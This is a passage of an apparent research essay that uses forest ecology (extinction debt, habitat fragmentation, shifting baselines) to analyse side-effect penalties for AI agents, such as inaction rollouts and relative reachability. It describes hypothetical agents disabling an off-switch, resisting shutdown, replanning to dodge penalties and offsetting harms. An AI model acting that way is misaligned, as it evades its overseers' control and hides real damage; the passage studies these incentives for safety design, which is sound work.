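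*Habitat destruction and the extinction debt* (1994), by Tilman, May, Lehman and Nowak, extended the model to many competing species. As destruction increases, species die out in order from the best competitor to the poorest, so an abundant, dominant species may be among the first to die out, though long after the clearing. The more fragmented the habitat already is, the more extinctions each further loss causes. *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt revisited* objects that this model fits a general fall in fecundity but not every kind of habitat destruction. It argues that repeated random disturbance needs a different model, and it recommends the species–area relation for a region that loses part of its habitat while the rest stays undisturbed.

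### A curve with no threshold

The species–area relation estimates how many species an area contains:

S = cAᶻ

S is the number of species and A is the area. The constant c is unrelated to the colonization rate, and it cancels out in a comparison of the same region before and after a loss. The exponent z determines how quickly the number of species changes with area, and 0.25 is a conventional value. If half the area disappears, the share of species remaining is 0.5 to the power of 0.25, or about 84 per cent, so about 16 per cent are lost. Losing 90 per cent of the area eliminates about 44 per cent of the species.

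A per-step penalty works better with this curve than with a threshold. Suppose the forest contains 1,000 species and V is the number that the formula predicts. The first clearing lowers V by about 2.5 species and the seventieth by about 6, and the seventy penalties add up to 260. Every clearing is penalized, and no single penalty accounts for most of the loss. A designer who thought that 60 patches were standing when there were really 50 would set the next penalty somewhat too low. With a threshold, the same mistake could make the penalty zero when it should cover the whole loss.

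The curve becomes steep at the end. According to the formula, the last patch alone would still have 316 of the original 1,000 species, and clearing it would destroy them all. The relation is not very reliable at that extreme, but it shows that some clearings can do more harm than others even without a threshold.

The curve and the threshold can both be right, because the curve describes the number of species and the threshold describes a single species. Fahrig (2003) notes in *Effects of Habitat Fragmentation on Biodiversity* that species differ in how much habitat a landscape must have before they occur there. If one species disappears at 80 patches, another at 55 and the beetle at 30, the total can fall smoothly even though each species disappears abruptly. A penalty on the number of species would then usually detect some loss at each clearing, while a penalty that protected only the beetle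 would still change in a single large step. The designer can't use the formula to determine which species will disappear next, or whether it lives anywhere else.

### Evidence for thresholds in the field

Ovaskainen and Hanski offer field evidence from the Glanville fritillary, a butterfly that lives in about 4,000 dry meadows in the Åland Islands of Finland. Metapopulation capacity correctly ranked networks of meadows by how much of each the butterfly occupied, and many networks were below an apparent extinction threshold. It also ranked networks of habitat for the three-toed woodpecker. These results support the theory well, but they compare different places instead of following one place as people cleared it. In the same year, Fahrig found very few direct tests of whether species disappear at a threshold or decline in proportion to their habitat.

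Many of the published thresholds come from comparisons between landscapes. For example, Fahrig cites a study in which the isolation of a patch affected badger density only where forest covered less than 20 per cent of the landscape. The study's author attributed this to how the forest was arranged. Fahrig considers a threshold in the total amount of forest more likely, because an isolated patch usually has little forest around it.

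Leite, Mariano-Neto and Rocha (2018), in *Biodiversity thresholds in invertebrate communities*, report that the thresholds documented for whole communities, mostly of vertebrates and plants, lay between 30 and 50 per cent habitat cover. They sampled dung beetles in ten landscapes of 3,600 hectares each in Brazil's Atlantic Forest, with forest cover from 5 to 55 per cent. They compared several patterns of response to forest cover, including no response, a straight line and an S-shaped curve with a sudden drop. For the forest species, competing patterns fitted equally well. Ten landscapes are few for telling a threshold from a straight line, and a designer with only such data could not say with confidence at what level of forest cover a penalty should rise.

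The evidence for the mechanism is better. *Immigration Rates in Fragmented Landscapes* reports that fewer individuals of *M. incanus*, a small mammal of the Atlantic Forest, moved into patches where the landscape had little forest. In the Levins model, a population fails because of such a drop in immigration. The drop came at a level of forest cover similar to the 30 per cent or less that an earlier review of birds and mammals had suggested as a "fragmentation threshold", below which the size of a patch begins to affect the animals in it. Passing this threshold may be a step towards extinction, but a species can still persist below it.

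Pardini, Bueno and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Beyond the Fragmentation Threshold Hypothesis* that nobody had yet tested this idea robustly. They regard the total amount of native vegetation as perhaps the most important property in determining when a human-modified landscape will shift irreversibly. The invented forest's limit of exactly 30 patches is therefore plausible as an order of magnitude, but a designer should not copy it for a real species.

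### Does the arrangement of the patches matter?

If 40 patches remain, they might form one block or 40 separate islands. A penalty that only counts patches treats these landscapes the same, which is enough if only the amount of habitat matters. But if the arrangement matters too, clearing a patch that joins two halves of the forest does more harm than clearing one at the edge.

Ecologists have argued about this for more than three decades. Fahrig argues that people usually break up habitat by removing some of it, so researchers often blame fragmentation for damage that the loss caused. Her 2003 review found 17 studies that separated the two. Habitat loss generally had a much larger effect than fragmentation, and when breaking up a given amount of habitat had any effect, that effect was at least as likely to be positive as negative. In one study of 15 bird species of old forest, six were more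 abundant where the forest was more broken up and one was less abundant.

Splitting habitat into smaller patches could plausibly harm or help animals. Patches can be too small to sustain a population, and birds that nest near forest edges often lose more young to predators. But many small patches tend to be closer together than a few large ones with the same total area, so animals may move between them more easily.

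*Is habitat fragmentation bad for biodiversity?* (Fahrig, Arroyo-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) cites a larger review in which over 70 per cent of responses to fragmentation were not statistically significant and 76 per cent of the significant ones were positive. So fewer than 23 per cent of all responses were significantly positive, and at most about 7 per cent were significantly negative. These figures are evidence against the view that fragmentation is usually harmful, but they don't show that it is usually beneficial. A non-significant result can also come from a study too small to detect an effect.

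Under Fahrig's habitat amount hypothesis, the number of species at a site depends on how much habitat surrounds it, and the size and isolation of the patch have no additional effect for a given amount of habitat. According to *What the habitat amount hypothesis does and does not predict* (2021), the hypothesis can still predict that fragmentation raises or lowers the average number of species per site across a region.

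In *Species turnover does not rescue biodiversity in fragmented landscapes*, Gonçalves-Souza, Chase and colleagues (2025) combined 37 studies from six continents, covering 4,006 taxa. They found fewer species in fragmented landscapes than in continuous ones, both within patches and across the landscape as a whole, so differences between patches had not made up for the losses. By contrast, Dambros, Junqueira Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Beta-diversity buffers fragmented landscapes against local species losses*, had found support for the idea that the total can stay high even if every patch has few species, because each patch may have different ones.

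Fahrig and colleagues replied in 2026 by reanalysing the same data with continuous measurements in place of the two categories, according to a preprint by Martínez Lanfranco. Once they controlled for the amount of habitat, they found no independent evidence of an effect of fragmentation. Martínez Lanfranco agrees that researchers must control for habitat amount but argues that doing so is not enough to support such a strong conclusion. A general reason for caution is that if the most fragmented landscapes are nearly always those with the least habitat, a statistical adjustment has few cases from which to separate the two effects.

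Martínez Lanfranco and Bayne, in *Reframing the habitat fragmentation debate around the inferential targets*, add that the rival theories differ mainly in how the effect of arrangement changes as habitat becomes scarce. Most studies have not estimated this change. An average effect across landscapes with plenty of forest and those with little could be near zero even if arrangement mattered a great deal in the sparse ones. Some models predict that fragmentation starts to matter when habitat falls below 20 to 30 per cent of the landscape, but Fahrig found no convincing evidence of this in 2003.

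Everyone in this dispute agrees that losing habitat is harmful. iDiv, a German biodiversity research centre, quotes a comment on the 2025 study that restoration matters more than choosing between one large forest and many small ones. Counting patches is therefore a reasonable first measure for a penalty while plenty of forest remains. It may become less reliable near the threshold, where the same count could describe a forest that still supports the beetle or one that no longer does.

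### What could grow back and what does

The best recent evidence on whether people leave cleared patches of tropical forest alone comes from *Small persistent humid forest clearings drive tropical forest biomass losses*, by Yidi Xu and colleagues. They used a bookkeeping method to track the carbon in aboveground vegetation from 1990 to 2020. They subtracted the carbon lost when forest disappeared or was damaged, then added carbon back for each year of any regrowth, using recovery curves that varied by location.

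The account distinguished deforestation from fire and other damage. According to *Small Deforestation Clearings Drive Massive Carbon Losses in Tropical Forests*, a release from LSCE, the French laboratory that co-led the study, the study's maps had a resolution of 30 metres, fine enough to show clearings well under a hectare. ESA's *Disturbed tropical forest patch sizes* (2026) lists the five size classes, from 0–2 hectares to more than 1,000.

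Disturbed humid forests lost a net 15.6 ± 3.7 billion tonnes of carbon, while disturbed dry forests had roughly no net change. Fires released a great deal of carbon, but long-term regrowth offset it. Clearings under two hectares did not recover this way, so they account for about 56 per cent of the net loss while covering about 5 per cent of the disturbed area.

A simplified example shows how such a small area can account for so much of the loss. Suppose a fire burns 95 hectares of forest and a farmer clears 5, and each hectare loses 100 tonnes of carbon. At first, the fire accounts for 95 per cent of the loss and the farm for 5 per cent. If the burned land later regains 96 tonnes per hectare and the farm regains none, the net loss is 380 tonnes from the fire and 500 from the farm, which raises the farm's share to about 57 per cent. The 56 per cent that Xu and colleagues report is likewise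 a share of the carbon still missing after regrowth, not of all the carbon that people and fires had removed.

LSCE reports that small-scale agricultural expansion and degradation account for over 97 per cent of net carbon losses in Africa, and that repeated disturbance sharply reduces how much carbon young forests can take up. Kalamandeen, Gloor and colleagues found in *Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (2018) that small clearings in the Amazon became more common between 2001 and 2014. At least in these regions, it would be a mistake to ignore a clearing because it is small and its trees could grow back.

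Relative reachability can miss this loss because it counts a cleared patch as recoverable if the agent's best available policy would let it regrow, even if no one will actually do so. In the undiscounted version, a clearing that becomes a permanent pasture gets no penalty if the agent could abandon the pasture later. Many of the small clearings in the tropics were presumably reversible in this sense for years, but the forest did not grow back.

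An inaction rollout can correct this, but only if it models what other people will do. If a contractor's machine clears a patch and the simulation then leaves the land empty, the trees return within ten simulated years. If the simulation includes the farmer who hired the contractor, the pasture remains and the penalty can reflect a lasting loss. A wrong forecast could also make the penalty too high, for instance if it predicts that the pasture will remain where farmers usually abandon their plots after a few harvests.

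A burned forest that regains its carbon may not regain all its species, and a clearing that removes little carbon could destroy the only place where a species lives. *The erosion of biodiversity and biomass in the Atlantic Forest biodiversity hotspot* used 1,819 field surveys to measure both biomass and tree species. On average, forest fragments had 25 to 32 per cent less biomass and 23 to 31 per cent fewer tree species. The number of trees belonging to endemic species, which grow nowhere else, was 42 per cent lower. A penalty based on biomass would have understated the loss of these endemic trees, which are the hardest to replace.

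## Losses that come long after the action

A survey of a forest fragment can also understate the damage because some of the species it records are already dying out. An old tree may stand for decades in a fragment where none of its seedlings will survive. Ecologists use the term extinction debt for species that are still present but will die out because of past habitat loss. The term comes from *Habitat destruction and the extinction debt*, in which Tilman and colleagues called such extinctions "a future ecological cost of current habitat destruction".

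A per-step penalty can miss a delayed extinction because, by the time the species disappears, it would have disappeared even if the agent had done nothing that day.

### Why populations outlast their habitat

*The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* distinguishes two ways an extinction debt can arise. Clearing can leave small, isolated populations that are prone to die out eventually, or a pressure such as pollution or over-harvesting can slowly reduce numbers across a whole community. In both cases the last individuals may live a long time, especially if they are perennial plants or large animals.

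The Levins equation gives a rough estimate of how long the losses take. If people cleared all but 10 of the 100 patches at once, at random, and never let the cleared ones regrow, the number of patches with beetles would fall to one after about 85 years. With 20 patches left, it would take about 190 years, and with 30, exactly at the extinction threshold, about 950. Near the threshold, new populations almost replace the lost ones, so the decline is very slow. (Random events would probably wipe out such a sparse population much sooner.) Kuussaari and colleagues likewise concluded in *Extinction debt* (2009) that extinction debts are most likely in species with long generations and in populations close to their threshold.

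### Measuring a debt

Waiting to see which species die out takes too long, so ecologists look for indirect signs of future extinctions. *Half-millennium evidence suggests that extinction debts of global vertebrates started* lists three approaches, which rely on past habitat, past communities or stable habitats. The first is the most common because old maps and aerial photographs are easier to find than old species lists. If the number of species in a place matches the area of habitat fifty years ago better than the area today, some of those species are probably left over from when the habitat was larger.

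In *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels*, Krauss, Bommarco and colleagues (2010) applied this test to 147 grasslands in Estonia, Finland, Germany, Spain and Sweden. For most sites they had photographs taken 36 to 49 years apart. They counted only species that depend on grassland or clearly prefer it, and compared how well past and current area predicted the number of species. For plants, the best predictor was the patch's past area, with a statistical support score of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other three predictors scored between 0.54 and 0.58. For butterflies, current area scored 0.997 and no other predictor scored above 0.37.

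This is probably because butterflies are short-lived, so the species that the smaller grasslands could not support had already disappeared, while many long-lived plants were still there. The evidence is weaker than the scores suggest, though. Past and current areas were correlated in most of the countries, and when Krauss and colleagues analysed each country separately, only Germany showed even a weak sign of a debt in plants. They could not say how many plant species will eventually disappear.

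Jamin, Peintinger and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for a possible extinction debt in Swiss wetland specialist plants*, studied the canton of Zürich, which lost 90 per cent of its wetlands in 150 years. They compared past and current wetland area, and also used wetlands that had shrunk little to predict how many species the shrunken ones should contain. *Time‐lagged effects of habitat fragmentation on terrestrial mammals in Madagascar* estimated that 22 per cent of 157 non-flying mammal species will lose at least a tenth of their habitat area as isolated populations die out.

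Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016) give the broadest estimate of how long extinctions take after habitat loss. Their paper, *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, fits a model to 385 observations from 43 studies. For birds in a remnant of 10 square kilometres, the model predicts that half of the extinctions will take 351 years but the first will come in less than 10. In a remnant of 1,000 square kilometres, the first comes after about 32 years. The model assumes that the habitat disappears suddenly and never regrows. A designer who wanted a penalty to cover such losses would therefore have to look years or decades ahead to include the first extinction, and centuries ahead to include most of them.

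### Nobody pays when the beetle dies

Suppose now that the beetle in the forest of 100 patches dies out only once the forest has spent thirty years with 30 or fewer patches. An agent clears seventy patches and then cuts the regrowth on all of them once a year. If it stops, the seventy patches will have grown back ten years after the last cutting. The beetle is worth 0.5, as before, and the rest of this example ignores any penalty for the trees.

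The beetle dies out in year 30. The stepwise inaction baseline for that year is the same forest without that year's cutting, and the beetle dies out there too, so the agent receives no penalty. It also received no penalty for the beetle when it cleared the seventieth patch, because the beetle was still alive afterwards. No other year brings a penalty for the loss, although the agent alone caused it. In the algebra for adding up penalties, the beetle's disappearance now counts as change that would have happened anyway.

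*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with a shorter delay, in which an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. By the time the vase hits the ground, a broken vase is already the default outcome.

### How an inaction rollout works

The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, which applies the penalty at the action that made the loss unavoidable. After each action, a program simulates the future from both the actual state and the stepwise inaction baseline, assuming that the agent does nothing more. The penalty depends on how the two futures differ. If the agent has just put a vase on a conveyor belt that will drop it two steps later, the vase breaks only in the future simulated from the actual state, so the agent is penalized immediately.

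Turner and colleagues compare the futures at a single later step. This is simple but misses anything that happens after that step. In their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all future steps, with less weight on later ones:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) · [V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …]

s₀ is the state s, s₁ is the state after one step of doing nothing, and so on. The penalty compares RV for the actual state with RV for the baseline.

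A calculation by Turner and colleagues shows how much a rollout can change the penalty. An agent will be switched off unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary reward is 1 point for every step it stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once makes 250 points attainable. Idling for one step leaves 249 attainable, because the agent could still disable the switch next. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling the switch is therefore only 1. With a rollout long enough to include the shutdown, the penalty is close to 250, because it compares staying on with being off.

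For the beetle, a long and accurate rollout gives these results:

- **Cuttings 1 to 19:** If the agent stopped after the nineteenth cutting, the forest would be back in year 29, in time to save the beetle. The beetle survives in both simulated futures, so the agent pays nothing.
- **Cutting 20:** If the agent stopped after this cutting, the forest would be back in year 30, which is too late. Without the cutting it would be back in year 29. The agent pays 0.5.
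- **Cutting 21 onwards:** The beetle dies out in both futures, so the agent pays nothing.

One cutting carries the whole penalty, and the total is correct. This holds generally in a predictable world. Let W(s) be the value that V finally reaches if the agent does nothing from state s onwards. Doing nothing for one step and then continuing to do nothing is the same as doing nothing throughout, so W(s′(t)) equals W(s(t−1)). The charges then add up to

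Σ [W(s(t−1)) − W(s(t))] = W(s(0)) − W(s(T))

An agent that plans ahead can also avoid the penalty by sparing just one patch after the nineteenth cutting. Then 31 patches will stand in year 29 and the beetle will survive, while the agent keeps the other 69 clear.

### When the rollout misses the loss

All of this depends on the length of the rollout. If the rollout covers nine years, then at the twentieth cutting it ends in year 29, when the beetle is alive in both futures. At the twenty-first it reaches year 30, when the beetle is gone from both, so the agent is never penalized for the loss. Naiff and Goel say that choosing a long enough rollout is one of the main problems with this kind of baseline. Turner and colleagues found that the length made no difference in their gridworlds as long as the rollout included the relevant events, but their episodes lasted at most 20 steps.

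Averaging over all future steps avoids a fixed cut-off, but discounting reduces the penalty. With γ at 0.99 and one step per year, the penalty for the beetle is 0.45 instead of 0.50. A loss 351 years ahead, the half-life for birds in 10 square kilometres, would count for about 3 per cent of its full value.

The simulation also has to include the delayed extinction. *Species Extinction Curves Under Emergent Spatiotemporal Land‐Use Processes* uses a common simplification, in which a species dies out immediately once people have converted its entire range, and not before. In such a simulation, the beetle would survive as long as any patch remained, and the agent would receive no penalty. If the model instead had the beetle die out as soon as 30 patches were left, the agent would be penalized for the seventieth clearing. That would place the extinction decades too early, but this may well be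 the safer mistake.

Even a model with the right mechanism can get the date wrong. If it assumes a delay of 35 years, it applies the penalty to the twenty-fifth cutting. The agent then spares a patch after the twenty-fourth, but that patch grows back only in year 34, four years after the beetle has died out. A model that accounts for uncertainty about the delay does better. If it assigns equal probability to every delay from 21 to 40 years, the penalty begins at the eleventh cutting, at 0.025.

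Learning the delay from experience would be difficult. *Impacts of biodiversity-dependent ecosystem service debts on the safe operating space* advises caution about judging recent interventions by what happens soon afterwards. The rule that Overman and Bayati use raises the penalty after a harmful step, so it would leave the penalty unchanged for thirty years and raise it only after the beetle was gone.

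### The open door

A rollout can penalize an action correctly and still give the agent no reason to repair the damage. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in 2020 with a thought experiment. An agent opens the front door of a house to go to a shop. The wind will knock over a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it.

Suppose the agent loses 5 points for a broken vase and 1 point for the time it takes to close the door. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts a broken vase, and the agent loses 5 points. One step later, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The agent's total loss is 5 points if it walks away and 6 if it closes the door, so it walks away.

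The same reasoning applies to replanting. Suppose planted saplings would bring the forest back in five years instead of ten. After the twentieth cutting, natural regrowth is too slow to save the beetle, but planting in any year up to 24 would still save it. The agent has already been penalized 0.5, however, and planting would not reverse that. Under relative reachability, planting would take effort and gain the agent nothing. Under a penalty like attainable utility, which also penalizes gains, the agent would be penalized another 0.5 for saving the beetle. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that penalizing improvements can stop an agent from making desirable changes.

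Conservation depends heavily on this period between the damage and the extinction. Kuussaari and colleagues point out that restoration can still help while a doomed species persists, and Halley and colleagues recommend reconnecting and restoring habitat remnants before the first extinction. A stepwise penalty gives an agent no incentive to do this work. A designer can reward replanting separately or leave it to someone else, but then somebody has to notice that it is needed, and the penalty was supposed to cover damage that the designer had not thought of.

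### Measuring from the start instead

Krakovna and colleagues propose fixing this by going back to the baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start, so it never leaves the house and the vase stays intact. Under this baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase if it leaves the door open, but not if it closes the door.

They built this baseline into a reward for being able to complete future tasks. The agent earns it only for tasks that a reference agent, which had done nothing so far, could also complete. In a predictable world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In gridworld tests with exact calculations, the agent caused no side effects and left the sushi alone. With a neural network instead, it caused about one side effect per episode in the hardest world, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward. The tests used sushi, a vase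 and boxes but not the door, so only the argument supports closing it.

In the forest, the baseline would be 100 standing patches with beetles. Each year, the agent would receive a penalty of 0.01 for each missing patch. Planting that restored a patch five years early would reduce the total penalty by 0.05, so the agent would plant whenever planting lowered its reward by less than that. But the penalties would no longer add up to the loss, because a patch missing for ten years would add 0.10 instead of 0.01. The designer would have to choose a smaller weight to allow for this.

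More seriously, this baseline brings back harmful offsetting, as with the rescued vase. If the agent receives its whole reward on the day it completes a track between two villages, it can then reduce its penalty by planting trees on the track. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to undo effects that only helped it do the task, such as the open door, and to keep those that were its purpose. They suggest rewarding every state in which the task is complete. If the agent received 0.05 a year while the track was usable and lost 0.01 a year for the missing patch, it would leave the track alone.

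Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to continuing to reward the agent after it completes its task. A reward large enough to keep the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore side effects of the completed task. Many tasks have no distinct point of completion. An agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished also has a reason to resist being switched off. They suggest using a causal graph to identify the consequences of reaching the goal, so that a penalty could discourage the agent from undoing those consequences but let it undo everything else. This would require a known graph and a clear goal, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

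### What will the agent do next?

An inaction rollout simulates the agent doing nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that this misrepresents the effects of any action that is part of a sequence. If the agent jumps, for example, the simulation leaves out its preparation for landing. They propose simulating what the agent would do next, such as following its current policy, while keeping inaction for the baseline.

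The agent in the forest also keeps cutting the regrowth every year. How much it is penalized for the loss of the beetle depends on what the simulation assumes about later years.

| After a cutting, the agent | If it skips a cutting, the agent | Charges for the beetle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| stops | stops | 0.5 at cutting 20 | 0.5 |
| continues every year | stops | 0.5 at each of cuttings 1 to 20 | 10 |
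| continues every year | resumes the next year | none | 0 |

The second row is Lindner and colleagues' proposal. It starts penalising the agent nineteen years earlier than the inaction rollout does, and the agent can avoid all of these penalties by planning to spare a patch. If it carries on, they add up to twenty times the beetle's value. The third row gives no penalty, because skipping one year never gives the trees the ten years they need. It may still look like the most realistic comparison, because it simulates the agent's real behaviour on both sides.

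Simulating the agent's real policy could also solve the open-door problem. An agent that was going to close the door would receive no penalty for opening it, and one that was going to leave it open would receive a penalty of 5. This works only if the agent keeps to its plan. If it can replan at each step, it can open the door while intending to close it, avoid the penalty, and then gain nothing by closing it.

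Naiff and Goel discuss a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed period and the penalty compares that plan with doing nothing for the same period. Opening and closing a door within one plan then incurs no penalty. They think incentives to undo recent changes are mostly useful, but reversing old changes can do harm because people may have made decisions that depend on them. Villagers may have built houses along the track, for instance. The period still has to be long enough. With a thirty-year plan, the agent in the forest receives a penalty of 0.5 for the beetle. With three consecutive ten-year plans, each judged by whether the beetle is alive at the end, it receives no penalty. The beetle is still alive at the end of the first two plans, and by the start of the third it is too late for stopping to save it.

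## Shifting baselines in people and in penalties

Splitting thirty years into three plans hides the beetle's disappearance because each plan starts from the forest the last one left. Daniel Pauly, a fisheries scientist, described a similar habit among his colleagues in a one-page essay of 1995, "Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries". He argued that each generation of researchers took the fish stocks of its own time as its baseline. Earlier declines are then left out of the comparison, and a depleted sea can seem healthy.

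Shifting baseline syndrome now means the gradual lowering of what people take to be the normal state of nature. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, suggest that it reinforces itself, because lowered expectations lead to further degradation, which lowers expectations again. People noticed the pattern before it had a name. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, quote an Australian fisheries official, H. C. Dannevig, who reported in 1903 on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was unchanged or declining. Their answers changed steadily with age.

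Researchers distinguish two ways people's baselines can shift. In generational amnesia, younger people never learn what the place was like before their time, so a villager who grew up when 60 of a forest's 100 patches were left takes 60 for the whole forest. In personal amnesia, people forget what they saw themselves and believe that present conditions have always held, so a villager who once walked through all 100 patches now remembers 60. An older neighbour could correct the first villager, but if the neighbours have forgotten too, only a record such as a map or a photograph will help.

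### What counts as evidence

Older people often say there used to be more fish or birds. They may be right, or they may be nostalgic about a place that has hardly changed. In *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation* (2009), Papworth, Rist, Coad and Milner-Gulland therefore set two conditions for identifying the syndrome. The ecosystem must really have changed, and any change people perceive must be consistent with the biological data. If both are met, a difference in perceptions by age or experience suggests generational amnesia, while describing the present accurately but thinking the past was the same suggests personal amnesia. Their cases included hunters in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea and a study of birds. The bird study covered a small area and had only a short run of bird counts to compare with people's answers.

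Some of the most striking studies meet only half of this standard. McClenachan, in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in photographs taken on the docks at Key West between 1956 and 2007. Throughout that period, the boats went to much the same reefs and their crews hung up the day's largest catches. The average trophy fish shrank from 19.9 kilograms to 2.3 kilograms. Part of the drop came from bans on catching two large species of grouper, but average length still fell significantly when McClenachan left out the protected species. The price of a trip did not fall. We would expect this if customers no longer knew what a large fish was, but they may also have been paying for a day at sea, and nobody surveyed them to find out.

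A study of fishers in the Gulf of California found that the oldest generation knew of five times as many depleted species as the youngest and could name four times as many depleted fishing sites. The study has no matching data on the fish, so this mainly shows that older fishers have seen more.

For *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) surveyed 330 people in south-east England about ten bird species with volunteer counts going back to 1966. Each person ranked the species they recognized from most to least common, once for the present and once for the year they turned 18. The researchers then correlated each ranking with one based on the counts for the same place and year.

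Younger and older people described the present about equally well, but older people described the past better, even though they were remembering further back. The correlation rose by 0.007 for each year of age, or 0.28 over forty years, on a scale from −1 to 1. But everyone answered about their own youth, so the survey measured how well people remembered the birds they grew up with. Asking 25-year-olds about 1970 would test generational amnesia more directly. When people judged whether each species had increased or declined, age made no significant difference.

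Personal amnesia was rare. Of the 199 people who had lived in the region at both times and whose local birds had changed, 37 gave the same ranking for both, but only four of these (2 per cent of the 199) described the present perfectly and projected it onto the past.

It is harder to tell from this survey whether the syndrome weakens support for conservation. The detailed results, reprinted in Jones (2021), *The role of shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, show that older people gave higher priority to the house sparrow and the tree pipit, both in steep decline. But age made no difference for the cuckoo, which is also declining, and older people tended to give higher priority to the blue tit and the goldfinch, which are becoming more common. Older people may simply be more concerned about birds.

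### How common is it?

The broadest synthesis is *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* (Soga and Gaston, 2024), which covers 73 studies with 77 measures of what people of different ages considered normal or thought had changed. The direction was clear for 64 measures, and older people had the higher baseline in 55 of these (86 per cent). The pattern was strongest for fish and other depleted resources (22 of 23 measures) and weaker for climate (24 of 31). Only five measures concerned biodiversity loss, of which three fitted the pattern and two were unclear.

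Counting directions gives a small, weak study as much influence as a large one, and Soga and Gaston ignored statistical significance when they classified the results. They also warn that researchers who found no effect of age, especially in fisheries, may not have published. Most of the studies lacked precise information on past conditions, so they don't fully meet the 2009 standard, although nearly all took place where the environment was deteriorating. None followed the same people over time, so young and old may differ because of how they were brought up, while the population's overall baseline stays the same.

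Some researchers have looked for the syndrome and not found it. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome in environmental managers?* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage or monitor birds in England. The participants' experience had no significant effect on how many birds of six species they thought their sites had, could have or should have. The sample was small, but so were the estimated effects, and the researchers concluded that a larger sample would probably not have revealed a practically important difference.

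*Forest Degradation as a Potential Driver of Shifting Baseline Syndrome* (da Silva, Centeno-Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study of a forest. The researchers asked more than 200 residents of two communities in north-eastern Brazil, one beside a degraded forest and the other beside a protected one, whether ten medicinal trees had become easier or harder to find since childhood or first contact. Older people were comparing the present with an earlier date, so after a long decline they should have been more likely to say the trees had become harder to find. Answers did not differ significantly by age in either community. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that elders may pass on what they know, and that people stay familiar with these trees because they also grow in small orchards. The study covered only two communities and did not count the trees, so its result is weak evidence.

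Researchers also invoke the syndrome more often than they test it. *Evidence of the shifting baseline syndrome in ethnobotanical research* found some sign of it in 54 per cent of 84 articles on people's knowledge of plants, but usually as an anecdote. Alleway and colleagues say that we lack empirical evidence of why baselines shift systematically and why nobody notices. It seems safe to say that older and younger people often differ in what they regard as normal. This could plausibly lead conservationists to set lower targets, but the one study of managers described here suggests the opposite.

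### A baseline that starts again

In a side-effect penalty, the baseline shifts without any psychological cause. The stepwise inaction baseline resets at every step. A starting-state baseline, or one of inaction since the start, lasts longer, but the start is normally the beginning of an episode (one run of the task) or of a deployment (the period when the agent is in use). When a designer installs a new version of the agent, its starting state is whatever the old version left behind.

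Suppose each deployment can, without penalty, remove up to 2 per cent of the forest standing when it starts. If each removes the full 2 per cent and nothing grows back, n deployments leave 100 × 0.98ⁿ of the original 100 patches. Fractions of a patch represent partial clearings.

| Deployment | Patches it finds | Patches it may clear | Patches it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100.0 | 2.0 | 98.0 |
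| 10th | 83.4 | 1.7 | 81.7 |
| 35th | 50.3 | 1.0 | 49.3 |
| 60th | 30.4 | 0.6 | 29.8 |

Every deployment keeps to its limit, but half the forest is gone after 35 deployments, and the sixtieth leaves fewer than 30 patches, too few for the beetle to survive. If the designer had measured the 2 per cent against the original forest, the first deployment would have used up the whole allowance, and clearing would have stopped with 98 patches left.

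The pace of deployments also matters. With one deployment a month, the sixtieth comes after five years, before any cleared patch has had the ten years it needs to regrow. With one a year, regrowth catches up with clearing and the forest settles at about 83 patches. A limit that resets can therefore be safe if the resource recovers faster than the deployments use it.

The loss goes unpenalized here because of the allowance, as it does when a tolerance applies to each action separately. Without the allowance, a flat penalty per patch would still add up to about 0.70, the share of the forest lost. If each deployment's penalty were instead the share it removed of the forest standing when it began, the sixty penalties would total 60 × 0.02, or 1.20, which is more than the loss. Under that rule, the penalty for clearing a whole patch is 0.01 when 100 stand and about 0.03 when 30 stand, so it rises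 as the forest becomes scarce. Keeping the moving baseline but dropping the allowance may work better than a flat penalty per patch.

Other losses happen between deployments. If farmers clear ten patches while no agent is at work, the next agent's starting state already lacks those patches. Restarting an agent can also remove its reason to clean up after itself. In the open-door example, a baseline of inaction since the start gave the agent a reason to close the door. If the designer restarts the agent on its way to the shop, the open door becomes part of the new starting state, and the agent no longer has that reason to close it.

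The sixtieth deployment would still incur a penalty for the beetle's disappearance if the measure included the beetle. But from the sixty-first onwards, the baseline would contain no beetles. Attainable utility could then penalize an agent for bringing some back from another forest, because that would change its surroundings. People can make a similar mistake. Alleway and colleagues mention that people have come to regard some recovering species as invasive or overabundant.

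Designers are unlikely to notice any of this during training if the simulator restores all 100 patches at the start of each episode, because the agent then trains thousands of times on the conditions of the first deployment and never on those of the sixtieth.

### Reading people's wishes from what is left

An agent can use the starting state as evidence of what people want, instead of penalizing every change from it. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, share Amodei and colleagues' premise that people's surroundings reflect what they want. If a vase is still intact in a room where someone has been walking, that person has probably been avoiding it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) applies the same idea to a carpet. If the carpet has no footprints even though people could have taken a short cut across it, a robot should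 probably stay off it too.

The algorithm considers different sets of preferences, written θ, that a person might have. For each, it works out how likely the person would have been to leave the world in the state the robot finds, s₀:
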